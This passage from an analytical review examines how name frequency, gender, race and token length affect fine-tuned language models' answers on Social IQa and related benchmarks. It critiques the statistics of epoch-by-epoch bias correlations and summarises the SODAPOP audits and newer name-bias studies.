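There is reason to doubt that the last layer is the cause, however. Wolfe and Caliskan note that GPT-2's last layer is poorly suited to studying the current word, because by then the model is preparing to predict the next one. Also, if the score for a multiple-choice answer comes from the last token in the text, as it usually does with GPT-2, the last-layer vector of an earlier name does not affect the score. The name can affect it only through its vectors in lower layers, which feed into later tokens. In that case, the pattern in the last layer could reflect a difference that arose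 in a lower layer, but it could not itself have changed the answers.

The third explanation is the training data. About 66% of the first names in Social IQa's training questions belong to the most common tenth of US names, and these account for 97% of all name occurrences. Fine-tuning therefore includes few examples with rare names. This could explain why the agreement gap appeared in GPT-2 only after fine-tuning, but not why the gap shrank in BERT and RoBERTa, which were fine-tuned on the same questions.

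Jeoung and colleagues recommend adding more varied names to the training data but did not test this. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the original names and one with rare and common names in equal numbers. If the training data cause the gap, it should be smaller in the second copy.

Fine-tuning can increase a model's dependence on frequency in other tasks too. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on whether one statement follows from another. Models tended to be right when frequency patterns favoured the correct answer and wrong otherwise, and fine-tuning on this task strengthened the tendency.

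### Pronouns

The indirect effect measures how much the answers change when the pronouns change but the name stays the same.

| Names | GPT-2, before | BERT, before | RoBERTa, before | GPT-2, after | BERT, after | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | .055 | .107 | .074 | .052 | .047 | .037 |
| Rare | .043 | .091 | .171 | .053 | .039 | .031 |
| Women's | .072 | .145 | .185 | .079 | .063 | .051 |
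| Men's | .030 | .059 | .034 | .026 | .025 | .018 |

Jeoung and colleagues say that fine-tuning "marginally reduced" this effect, which describes GPT-2 fairly but understates the change in BERT and RoBERTa. In BERT, the effect fell by more than half for every list of names. In RoBERTa, it fell by 47% to 82%. In GPT-2, it decreased slightly for frequent and men's names and increased slightly for rare and women's names. As with errors, the values before fine-tuning depend on a random scoring layer, so some of the decrease may have little to do with bias.

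The effect after fine-tuning was also 2.5 to 3 times as large for women's names as for men's in all three models. The models may respond more strongly to "he" with a woman's name than to "she" with a man's name. A longer list of women's names could also produce this pattern, because the published formula adds up the effects for all the names in a list. These figures have no p-values. They are a reason to investigate pronouns further but do not establish a gender bias.

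### Frequency, gender and stereotypes

Name frequency varies with race and gender. Wolfe and Caliskan counted names in reconstructions of the text used to train several models. In Wikipedia, the median count was 28,455 for White men's names and 1,566 for Black women's names. BERT's tokenizer kept 62% of White men's names whole, compared with 8% of Black women's names. Less consistent answers for rare names could therefore affect some groups more than others.

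It is hard to judge from the experiment how large this effect would be, because it compared only the most and least common names in the file. A name given to a handful of babies in 139 years is far rarer than one that is moderately common among Black or Hispanic Americans. Token length also explains only part of the differences between names, since An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that race, gender and token length each affect Social IQa models separately.

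After fine-tuning, the error rates for men's and women's names differed by about 0.2% in relative terms, or less than a tenth of a percentage point at BERT's usual accuracy. This is evidence against a large average gap between the two groups of names. But both effect sizes can be zero even when gender completely determines the answer. Suppose that, on the checkup question, a model chooses "call the doctor" for every woman and the answer about finishing projects for every man. Both answers are wrong, so the error rates are equal. All the names in each list get the same answer, so agreement is perfect in both lists and d_AGR is also zero.

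Comparing answers between the two lists, as well as within each one, would reveal this kind of bias. Neither effect size reflects which wrong answer the model chose for each name, so they cannot show whether its mistakes about women and men fit a stereotype.

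## Accuracy and bias followed epoch by epoch

Measuring a model before and after fine-tuning shows how much its bias changed, but not whether bias fell as accuracy rose during training. Jeoung and colleagues looked for such a link by comparing accuracy with both effect sizes at each epoch. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they concluded that accuracy gains were not significantly associated with the effect sizes. But the experiment had too few checkpoints to rule out an association, and some of the correlations were positive even though the bias shrank.

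### The 24 correlations

The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy and each effect size, with the p-value in brackets. d_ACC is the relative gap in error rates between two lists of names, and d_AGR is the relative gap in agreement. An asterisk marks a p-value below .05.

| Comparison | GPT-2, d_ACC | BERT, d_ACC | RoBERTa, d_ACC | GPT-2, d_AGR | BERT, d_AGR | RoBERTa, d_AGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
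| Frequent and rare names | .473 (.142) | −.427 (.190) | −.109 (.750) | .536 (.089) | −.500 (.117) | .500 (.170) |
| Men's and women's names | .045 (.894) | −.264 (.433) | .055 (.873) | −.555 (.077) | −.550 (.077) | −.591 (.056) |
| Frequent and rare men's names | .264 (.433) | −.609* (.047) | −.073 (.832) | .473 (.142) | −.645* (.032) | −.600 (.051) |
| Frequent and rare women's names | .618* (.043) | −.264 (.433) | .191 (.574) | .391 (.235) | −.418 (.201) | −.145 (.670) |

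A negative correlation means that the effect size tended to fall as accuracy rose. BERT has two significant correlations, −.609 for errors and −.645 for agreement, and both are for frequent and rare men's names. GPT-2 has one, .618, for errors on frequent and rare women's names, and RoBERTa has none.

Jeoung and colleagues do not state how many checkpoints went into each correlation, but it was probably 11, the untrained model plus one for each epoch. With 11 checkpoints and no ties, the Spearman formula becomes 1 − D/220, where D is the sum of the squared rank differences and is always even. Possible correlations are therefore about .009 apart, such as .600, .609 and .618, and all 24 values fit this pattern.

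The p-values fit too. The documentation for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, explains the usual method in *Spearman correlation coefficient*. It converts a correlation r from n points into

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

and looks up t in a standard table. For r = .618 and n = 11, t is 2.36 and the p-value is .043, as published. With ten checkpoints the p-value would be about .057, and GPT-2's result would not be significant. One p-value looks like a misprint: RoBERTa's correlation of .500 has a p-value of .17, while BERT's −.500 has .117.

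### Did fine-tuning reach a bottleneck?

Jeoung and colleagues also plotted agreement over the ten epochs, with separate lines for frequent and rare names. They describe the gap between the two lines as consistent for GPT-2 and BERT. RoBERTa's gap varied from epoch to epoch, but agreement was always higher for frequent names. They suggest that RoBERTa differs because its designers improved on BERT's training method.

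From this plot and the correlations, they infer that there is "some bottleneck" in fine-tuning. They say accuracy kept increasing while the effect sizes stayed relatively constant over parts of the training.

The effect sizes at the start and end only partly support this account, since GPT-2's agreement gap appeared during fine-tuning and BERT's shrank. Agreement in the plot lies roughly between 0.80 and 0.95, so BERT's gap was about 0.05 at first and 0.02 at the end. Most of that narrowing may have happened in the first epoch or two, and the gap may then have stayed level. If so, a bottleneck would be a fair description of the later epochs.

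The plot also covers only agreement. For errors, BERT's gap between frequent and rare names almost disappeared, so a bottleneck can't be preserving much of it.

### What 11 checkpoints can detect

With 11 points, a correlation has to be at least .60 in size, positive or negative, to reach a p-value of .05 by the usual formula. A moderate relationship would often go undetected. If the true correlation were .5 and the checkpoints were independent, the test would find it only about a third of the time. The true correlation would have to be about .76 for the test to succeed 80% of the time. (Both figures use Fisher's approximation, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty of a correlation.)

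A non-significant result from such a small sample is therefore weak evidence that accuracy and bias are unrelated. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a high p-value can never show that there is no effect, because its calculation assumes there is none. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of values compatible with the data. The correlation closest to zero in the table is GPT-2's .045, for errors on men's and women's names. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.57 to .63, so accuracy and bias could still be fairly strongly related in either direction.

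Small samples also distort the results that do reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments in language processing, warns that significant findings from underpowered tests are more likely to exaggerate an effect or get its direction wrong. Here, a correlation must be at least .60 in absolute value to be significant. If the true correlation were .1, every significant result would be at least six times its size, and about one in five would have the wrong sign.

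### Three significant results out of 24

If accuracy and bias were unrelated, 24 tests at the .05 level would produce 1.2 significant results on average. The chance of three or more would be about 12% if the tests were independent, but they are not, because each model's eight correlations use the same accuracy figures and many of the same names.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05/24, or about .0021. None of the 24 p-values is close to that. The largest correlation in the table is .645 in absolute value, and the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists .845 as the critical value for 11 points at a two-sided level of .002.

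One of the three results, BERT's −.609, narrowly misses significance at the 5% level even without the correction. The formula for t is an approximation, and according to SciPy's documentation, its p-values are accurate only for samples of more than 500. The York table is based on exact probabilities and gives a two-sided 5% threshold of .618, which GPT-2's result of .618 just reaches.

Patterns across the table may be more informative than single values. All eight of BERT's correlations are negative, but they share one accuracy curve, so they amount to much less than eight separate findings. The agreement gap between men's and women's names is more interesting because its correlations with accuracy are similar in three separately trained models (−.555, −.550 and −.591). The effect sizes were tiny and never significant, though, so this pattern needs to be checked in new training runs before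 it can be treated as a result.

### Checkpoints from one run are not independent

The p-values also take no account of the fact that each checkpoint continues from the last.

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) proved that the Spearman correlation between two such walks, even when they are unrelated, has a standard deviation that approaches about .47 as the walks get longer. For independent observations, the standard deviation would be .32 with 11 points and .02 with 2,000. With 2,000 points, the usual test treats any correlation above .044 in absolute value as significant, so nearly all pairs of unrelated walks would give a significant result.

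Based on a rough calculation from that standard deviation, 20–25% of pairs of unrelated random walks would have a correlation of at least .60 in absolute value. At that rate, 24 tests would produce about five false positives, more than the three significant results in the table.

A permutation test, which SciPy recommends for small samples, does not solve the problem. It compares the real correlation with those from randomly reordered data. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, point out that reordering destroys the link between neighbouring values. The shuffled correlations are then too weak, so the real one looks more unusual than it is.

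The amount of damage depends on both series. A rough correction used in climate research, which appears in *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences*, replaces the usual n − 2 degrees of freedom with

n × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂) − 2

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between neighbouring values within each series. Suppose r₁ is .75 for accuracy and r₂ is .5 for bias. The 11 checkpoints are then worth only five independent ones, and a correlation would have to reach about .88 to be significant. If r₂ is zero, the formula makes no correction at all, however smoothly accuracy rises. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) discuss such adjustments for ordinary (Pearson) correlations in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*. Applying one to 11 ranked values is only an illustration.

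Bias might vary almost independently from one epoch to the next. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks on tasks such as predicting people's incomes. The gap in performance between men and women changed sharply between consecutive epochs while overall performance stayed stable. The main cause was the order of the training examples. The sequences of gaps had an average correlation of .94 between runs with the same order but different starting weights, and .04 between runs with the same starting weights but different orders.

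These networks were far simpler than BERT, and Ganesh and colleagues measured them from epoch 100 onwards, when accuracy had settled. If fine-tuned language models behave the same way, dependence between checkpoints matters less than it seems, but the effect sizes at epoch 10 would depend a good deal on which examples happened to come last.

### When a positive correlation means less bias

The correlations use signed effect sizes, so a positive correlation means that the effect size rose. If it started below zero, a rise brings it closer to zero and reduces the bias.

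GPT-2's significant correlation is an example of this. The effect size for errors on frequent and rare women's names went from −.089 to .008, so the gap shrank by about nine tenths, even though the correlation of .618 with accuracy looks like growing bias.

The sign of the effect size can reverse its correlation with accuracy. Suppose accuracy rose at each of five checkpoints while the effect size went from −.089 to −.060, −.030, −.010 and .008 (the three middle values are invented). The correlation with accuracy is 1. Without the minus signs, the values are .089, .060, .030, .010 and .008, and the correlation is −1.

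The next table sets some of the correlations beside the effect sizes at the start and end of fine-tuning.

| Model and names compared | Measure | Before | After | Correlation with accuracy | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, frequent and rare women's | d_ACC | −.089 | .008 | .618 | Fell |
| GPT-2, frequent and rare | d_ACC | −.070 | .002 | .473 | Fell |
| GPT-2, frequent and rare men's | d_AGR | .003 | .017 | .473 | Grew |
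| GPT-2, frequent and rare | d_AGR | −.0004 | .013 | .536 | Grew |
| BERT, frequent and rare | d_ACC | .258 | .007 | −.427 | Fell |
| BERT, frequent and rare women's | d_ACC | .241 | .008 | −.264 | Fell |
| BERT, frequent and rare men's | d_AGR | .068 | .027 | −.645 | Fell |
| RoBERTa, frequent and rare | d_AGR | .048 | .012 | .500 | Fell |

GPT-2 has the same correlation, .473, for a gap in errors that almost disappeared and for a gap in agreement that grew more than fivefold, so the correlation alone cannot show whether bias increased.

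The effect was smaller after fine-tuning in 20 of the 24 comparisons, including all eight for BERT and all eight for RoBERTa. The four increases were all in GPT-2. Three were in the gap in agreement between frequent and rare names, and the fourth was a negligible rise, from .001 to .002, in the difference in errors between men's and women's names. However, many of the starting values were not significantly different from zero, and some of the decreases may only reflect the random scoring layer.

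### How one large drop can produce a weak correlation

BERT's gap in errors between frequent and rare names fell by 97%, but the gap's Spearman correlation with accuracy was only −.427 and not significant. Spearman correlation uses ranks, so a drop from .258 to .010 counts the same as a drop from .011 to .010 if the ranks are the same.

Suppose the untrained model has the lowest accuracy and the largest bias of the 11 checkpoints, the bias almost vanishes after one epoch, and accuracy and bias then vary at random. The correlation would average only −.25. Fine-tuning could therefore remove nearly all of a model's measured bias, and the correlation would usually not be significant. But if the large starting bias comes from the random scoring layer, it pushes the correlation towards −.25 even when accuracy and bias are unrelated for the rest of training. Negative correlations in the table would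 then be weaker evidence that better reasoning reduces bias.

RoBERTa's correlation of .500 for agreement on frequent and rare names is therefore puzzling. If its gap was largest and its accuracy lowest before training, the correlation could be at most .500, and only if the ten later checkpoints fell in exactly the same order by gap as by accuracy. The gap may instead have peaked at a later epoch. Alternatively, the .500 may be missing a minus sign, since the separate correlations for men's and women's names are both negative.

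### What a flat relative gap means

d_ACC is a relative gap, so it can stay flat over ten epochs even if the absolute gap shrinks and the model makes fewer extra mistakes.

This kind of improvement can look like growing bias. Suppose the error rate for the second list of names falls from 60% to 35% and the absolute gap falls from 6 percentage points to 4. The model makes fewer extra mistakes, but d_ACC rises from .10 to about .11. If this trend continued over several epochs, d_ACC would correlate positively with accuracy.

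For agreement, a constant effect size can hide a widening relative gap in disagreement. Suppose agreement is .88 for rare names and d_AGR is .022, so agreement for frequent names is about .90. Two rare names then get different answers about 12% of the time, compared with 10% for two frequent names, which makes the rate 19% higher for rare names. If agreement for rare names rises to .94 and d_AGR stays at .022, the rates of disagreement fall to 6.0% and 3.9%, but the rate for rare names is now 53% higher.

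### A better test

The most useful change would be to repeat the fine-tuning with many random seeds, which set the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did something similar for pre-training in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They followed ten versions of one language model, each trained with a different seed, through 40 checkpoints and reported 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. The overall bias score varied by about 4 percentage points between seeds, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19. The runs came from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty pre-training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds for fine-tuning and found that bias scores varied from run to run but showed stable patterns when averaged over seeds.

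Each run needs its own order of training examples. Results from Ganesh and colleagues suggest that if the runs shared one order, they might all show the same jump in bias at the same epoch, and the jump would look like a general effect of training.

Repeated runs also allow a valid test of whether accuracy and bias are linked. Using a principle that Yuan and Shou describe, a researcher would correlate accuracy with bias in the same run, then correlate one run's accuracy with another run's bias. If both merely change with time, the mismatched pairs will correlate about as strongly as the matched ones. Stronger correlations in the matched pairs would mean that a run's bias is linked to its own accuracy.

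This test needs few runs. Five accuracy curves and five bias curves can be matched in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about .008. With six runs, it falls to 1/720, or .0014, which would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 24 tests. Yuan and Shou's main method, which shifts one series in time, is for cases with only one run. It would not work on the original data, because it requires a series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time and at least 39 checkpoints to reach the .05 level.

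The analysis should start at epoch 1, because the scoring layer has learned something about the task by then. If most of the learning happens in the first epoch, several checkpoints within it would be more informative than nine later ones.

Accuracy is a noisy way to rank checkpoints that are nearly equal. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured the ratio of the spread of scores between models to the fluctuation between checkpoints of one model. On Social IQa, this ratio was 5.5 for accuracy and 48.0 for a score based on the probability of the correct answer. Their models were in pre-training, but a fine-tuned BERT also gives each answer a probability, which researchers could use instead of accuracy. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints is less promising, because it improved predictions of how larger models would rank across 30 benchmarks together but not on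 Social IQa.

Researchers should report the absolute size of each gap, in percentage points as well as in relative terms. The signed value still matters, because random error does not average out in absolute values. If two lists of names had equal true error rates and the measured gap varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average absolute gap would be 0.8 points. More precise measurements would reduce that figure and make it seem that bias had fallen.

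Finally, the researcher should decide in advance what range of changes is too small to matter. Halsey recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. Suppose ten runs show an average change in the absolute gap of −0.1 points between epochs 1 and 10, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 90% interval is −0.45 to 0.25. If the smallest change of interest is half a point, this would be evidence that the gap stayed about the same while accuracy rose.

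## Which wrong answers a fine-tuned model chooses for which names

The effect sizes in the ten-epoch experiment do not reflect which wrong answer a model chose. Researchers at the University of Maryland measured those choices directly in models with ordinary Social IQa accuracy. Their fine-tuned BERT chose wrong answers containing words such as "violent" slightly more often for Black women's names than for White women's. Race, gender and the number of tokens in a name each affected the model's mistakes.

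### How SODAPOP works

Most bias tests start from a list of stereotypes, so they miss any that the designer didn't think of. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a language model to supply the words, and the researcher chooses only the groups of names.

The method starts with a Social IQa context, a question and the correct answer. In one context, Tanisha has turned her hobby of crafting wooden furniture into a career. The question is how you would describe Tanisha, and the correct answer is "dedicated to her dreams".

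A program then hides one token of the correct answer, and RoBERTa suggests the ten most probable replacements. The program repeats this on the new sentences, replacing up to three tokens in total. The results for Tanisha include "devoted towards artistic dreams", "addicted with these dreams" and "married to a farmer". An and colleagues rated 936 such answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers averaged about 3.8 for both grammar and fluency, but only 1.8 for plausibility. Most are therefore readable but clearly wrong, although a few, such as "devoted towards artistic dreams", are arguably right.

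Each test question combines the correct answer with two of the generated ones. The researchers put different names into the context and record which answer the fine-tuned model chooses. For each name, they calculate how often each word misleads the model:

success rate = wrong answers containing the word that the model chose / all wrong answers containing the word

In a follow-up study, An and Rudinger generated 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" for the name Nichelle, and BERT chose 183 of them. The success rate is 183/5,457, or about 3.4%. (The paper prints 3.28%, which does not match these counts.)

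The relative difference compares the average success rates for two groups of names:

relative difference = (average for group 1 − average for group 2) / mean of the two averages

If a word has a success rate of 4% with one group and 3% with another, the relative difference is 1/3.5, or about .29. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which shuffles the names between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled gap exceeds the real one.

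### Results for BERT

An and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for two epochs. It scored 60.5% on the development set, slightly below the 63.3% that Sap and colleagues reported for BERT-base. They tested it with 220 names of Black, White, Asian and Hispanic men and women in 50 contexts, always asking how you would describe the person. This produced 19.2 million questions, or about 1,700 for each name in each context. After dropping rare words and function words, they had success rates for 443 words.

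The table compares Black women's names with White women's. A positive value means that the word misled BERT more often with Black women's names.

| Word | Relative difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| innocent | .060 | .00002 |
| dead | .042 | .005 |
| ally | .040 | below .00001 |
| violent | .039 | .00001 |
| funny | −.035 | .0001 |
| loud | −.036 | .000006 |
| outgoing | −.040 | .002 |

With 443 words tested, about 22 would have p-values below .05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about .0001. The p-values for "violent" and "funny" are below this threshold, but those for "dead" and "outgoing" are not.

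The differences are also small. If the average success rate for "violent" is around 3.4%, as it was for Nichelle, a relative difference of .039 is about 0.13 percentage points. BERT would make roughly one extra mistake for every 750 times it was offered a wrong answer containing the word.

The words also don't form a clear stereotype. An and colleagues point out that "dead" and "violent" are more negative than "outgoing" and "funny", but "innocent" and "ally" also worked better with Black women's names, as did "ofof", which is not a word (.029, p = .00002). A word's score depends on the whole answer that contains it, so some of these results may come from other words in the answer.

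The results were more coherent when An and colleagues tested each name on 109,830 versions of a single question. The words that misled the model more with Black women's names included "vicious" (.073), "brutal" (.071), "arrogant" (.065) and "ruthless" (.064). Those that misled it more with White women's names included "educated" (−.074), "caring" (−.063) and "sweet" (−.060). This is the study's best evidence for stereotype-linked errors, but it comes from one context, and the effect may be weaker or absent in others.

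The results for gender depend heavily on the context. In the same scene, "caring" and "sweet" misled the model more often with White women's names than with White men's, while "arrogant" and "ruthless" misled it more often with the men's. Across all 50 contexts, however, "college" and "leader" misled it more often with the women's names, and "married", "parents" and "pregnant" with the men's. An and colleagues say they cannot explain this reversal of the usual stereotypes.

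The way the wrong answers were generated may be partly responsible. RoBERTa appears to have produced a separate set for each name, so "pregnant" may have occurred in different sentences for men and women. An and Rudinger later pooled the answers generated for all the names, which avoids this problem.

An and colleagues also tested whether BERT's mistakes differed by group overall. They listed each name's 443 success rates and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the lists into two clusters without using the group labels. The clusters matched the real groups for 98% of the names of White women and White men, and for 90% of the names of White women and Black women. They matched for only 58% of the names of Black women and Black men, and for 52% of the names of Asian women and Asian men.

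These last two figures are no better than chance. The clusters have no labels, so the researcher matches them to the groups in whichever way fits better. With 50 names, random clusters would match about 56% of them correctly on average.

BERT therefore seems to treat White names differently from the rest, but the White names also come from an older generation than the Asian and Hispanic ones. The Black and White names came from an earlier bias test and include Peggy and Wilbur, while the Asian and Hispanic names came from records of babies born in New York City between 2012 and 2019.

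BERT has the information it would need to treat groups differently. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, reports that a simple classifier identified the race or ethnicity associated with a name from BERT's internal representation 83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

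### Comparison with human stereotypes

An and colleagues compared BERT's associations with human ones, using a survey in which Americans rated how society sees various groups on 16 pairs of opposite traits. On a scale from powerless (0) to powerful (100), for example, women averaged 46.8 and men 81.4.

The researchers ran SODAPOP on 12 contexts and collected the words with a p-value below .05. Three of the researchers independently matched each word to any traits it suggested, without knowing which group it came from. All three matched "brutal" with "threatening", for example. The researchers used the totals to order each pair of groups on each trait, then compared that order with the one in the survey. One trait pair, conservative and liberal, had no matching words.

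The last column of the table gives the probability of at least as many matches if each order were a coin flip.

| Names compared | Survey respondents | Matching orders (of 15) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White women's | White | 12 | 2% |
| Black and White women's | Black | 9 | 30% |
| White women's and men's | Men | 10 | 15% |
| White women's and men's | Women | 10 | 15% |

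Only the match with White respondents is clearly better than chance, and even that result is weaker than it looks because the 15 comparisons are not independent. The traits overlap, so a word such as "brutal" could make a group seem threatening, cold and unlikable at once.

BERT's mistakes did not always match the stereotypes reported in the survey. They implied that Black women are more powerful and dominant than White women, while both groups of respondents gave the opposite order. An and colleagues suggest that the survey asked about Black people in general, and stereotypes of Black women may differ. Another possibility is that words about violence also suggest power. BERT's mistakes also implied that White women are wealthier, colder and more traditional than White men, which contradicts the answers of both men and women in the survey.

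The comparison therefore gives modest support to the claim that BERT reproduces human stereotypes about race, and less to the claim about gender.

### Separating race and gender from token length

Tokenizers split many Black women's names into several pieces and keep most White men's names whole, so a difference between groups might come from the splitting. An and Rudinger tested this by sorting 686 names into 24 subgroups by race or ethnicity, gender and number of BERT tokens (one, two or three), with up to 30 names in each. They then compared subgroups that differed in only one of these respects.

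For each name, they calculated the success rates of 736 words. They then picked three names at random from each of two subgroups, averaged the success rates for each set of three to get a profile of its subgroup, and assigned every name to the closer profile. If the model treated the subgroups alike, about half the assignments would be right.

Nearly all accuracies were close to 100%, with p-values below .001. Single-token names of Black and White women were perfectly separable, so token length cannot explain the whole racial difference. Black women's single-token names were also distinguishable from their three-token names, so race and gender cannot explain all the differences. Among the exceptions, the method could not distinguish single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women.

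Perfect separation is possible even when the bias is small. Each name has 736 success rates, so tiny differences can be enough to tell two groups apart if they are consistent. The accuracy also doesn't measure whether the words fit a stereotype.

Name frequency could still explain some of the racial difference. An and Rudinger did not match the subgroups on frequency, and two single-token names can differ greatly in how often they appear in training text.

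The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2. These models differ from BERT in their training text and their tokenizer, which splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy", while BERT's keeps it whole. Their tests also had less data, with 608 names in total and only eight single-token names of Hispanic women, so smaller samples may explain some of the weaker results.

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* examined the token length of names in newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. It used 200 pairs of names matched on race, gender, frequency and number of letters. One name in each pair was a single token in all three models, and the other was two or three tokens.

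This study measured the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives at an intermediate layer, rather than the models' answers. Each adjective had a value, which was multiplied by its probability. In a fellowship application, for example, "excellent" counted as +5, "promising" as +0.94 and "lacking" as −3.13. Single-token names scored higher by an average of .131 for fellowships and .072 for hiring. The gaps were largest in Qwen and very small in Llama (.002 to .026). Ministral had almost no gap for fellowships and a reversed one for loans.

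Token length still seems to matter when names are similarly frequent, but its effect on a model's answers is uncertain because, by the final layer, the fellowship gap had shrunk and the hiring gap had changed direction. The frequency matching was also imperfect, since nobody outside the companies knows how often each name appeared in the models' training text.

Any such effect would differ between groups. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 65% of White men's names were a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, compared with 12% of Black women's names.

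### What one checkpoint can establish

In the Maryland audits, models with ordinary accuracy on Social IQa still made different mistakes for different groups of names. SODAPOP also found such differences in models that the researchers had tried to debias. But the audits cover only one checkpoint of each model, so they cannot show whether higher accuracy would reduce the differences. BERT's associations could have been stronger or weaker earlier in fine-tuning.

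An and Rudinger had already trained some of the models needed for a better test. They fine-tuned each model with several combinations of settings, including two, four and ten epochs, but audited only one version of each. Auditing the others would have shown how much the results vary between fine-tuning runs. It might have shown little about accuracy, though, since most versions of a model scored within one or two points of each other.

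Comparing the three models is also inconclusive. RoBERTa was much more accurate than BERT (70.5% against 60.5%) and showed weaker differences between names. But GPT-2 also showed weaker differences than BERT, and its accuracy was only 61.9%.

The obvious next step is to run SODAPOP at every epoch, but the result would depend on the measure. The relative difference, like the relative gap in errors, can stay flat while the gap in percentage points narrows. The accuracy of assigning names to groups could even stay at 100% as the gaps shrink, if the gaps remain consistent. A useful study would therefore report the success rates themselves.

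Even if the differences disappeared, the model could still be biased. An and colleagues warn against using SODAPOP to prove a model unbiased, because it tests only the names, contexts and words that the researcher includes.

### Newer models

Recent studies have tested larger models on other kinds of social judgement, with mixed results. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025), the closest to Social IQa, replaced nationalities in BBQ questions with typical first names. In a question about whose home is hard to sell because it smells, an Indian family and an Iraqi family became Santhosh's family and Hussein's family.

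When names replaced nationalities, GPT-4o's error rate on ambiguous questions like this one fell only to 68% of its original level, and GPT-4o mini's to 76%. Some of the errors also followed stereotypes. Claude Haiku's BBQ bias score was 9%, and Claude Sonnet's was 3.5%. These models are no longer current, but the results show that names alone can produce stereotyped errors in models far more capable than BERT.

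An describes an experiment that changed the names of two characters in film dialogues and had language models predict their relationship. The models were less likely to predict a romance when both names suggested the same gender or when the pair included an Asian name. The gender finding is harder to interpret than a Social IQa error, because same-gender couples are less common and the models could be reflecting that fact. That explanation doesn't apply to the finding about Asian names.

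Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, found no effect of gender on likability ratings. They asked 14 models to rate six fictional employees from 1 to 7, then swapped the names and pronouns, turning Dominic into Dominique, for example. The average rating was 4.22 before the swap and 4.21 after it.

But this comparison could easily miss a bias. The original profiles were balanced between men and women, so the swapped ones were too, and a model that rated every woman half a point higher would give both sets the same average. A separate test avoided this problem by changing only the pronouns of an employee called Alex Wilson. It also found no significant effect, but it used only one profile.

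Models show clearer preferences when they have to choose between names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, White and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest, and the preferences varied greatly with the sentence.

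By contrast, *EconEvals* (2025) varied only the user's name in a test of economic patience and found no significant racial difference in any of six models. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed a significant gender difference, with average scores of 13.0% and 12.3%.

The test format may explain part of this contrast. A very slight preference can decide the answer when a model has to pick one of two names, but it may barely change the rating when the model judges one person at a time. Social IQa falls between these formats because it asks about one person but forces a choice between answers.

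Tests with explicit labels cannot replace tests with names. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas about people from different groups and scored each group by subtracting the percentage of decisions against it from the percentage in its favour. When first names replaced labels for race and gender, the average score fell for most models.

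## Comparing more accurate with less accurate models

Larger models generally make fewer errors, including fewer that depend on gender. In several studies, however, a larger share of their remaining errors fit a stereotype. Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ widely in bias.

### Model size and gendered errors

Tal and colleagues tested eight models on Winogender, a set of paired sentences about occupations. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, an engineer informs a client that "she" or "he" would need more time to complete the project. The pronoun refers to the engineer in both versions. But most engineers are men, so a model that relies on the stereotype may take "she" to mean the client.

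The models had to judge whether a second statement, such as one saying that the engineer needed more time, followed from the sentence. Tal and colleagues had already fine-tuned them on general questions of this type. They counted an error as gendered if the model got only one version of a pair right, because when it gets both wrong, the pronoun has made no difference. A gendered error is stereotypical if the model fails on the version that conflicts with the stereotype, and anti-stereotypical if it fails on the version that fits it.

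The table gives each type as a percentage of all the model's errors.

| Model | Gendered (%) | Stereotypical (%) | Anti-stereotypical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| T5-base | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| T5-large | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| T5-3B | 17 | 16 | 1 |

Within each family, the larger models were more accurate and had higher parity scores, meaning they gave the same answer to both sentences in more of the pairs. They therefore made fewer gendered errors, although a larger share of their errors was stereotypical.

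A rise in the gendered share of errors is not in itself strong evidence of bias. If a model made mistakes at random, with an error rate of e on every sentence, the gendered share of its errors would be 1 − e, the chance of getting the other version of the sentence right. That share would rise from 60% to 90% as the error rate fell from 40% to 10%, even without stereotyping. The measured shares are much lower because the two versions are so alike that models usually get both right or both wrong.

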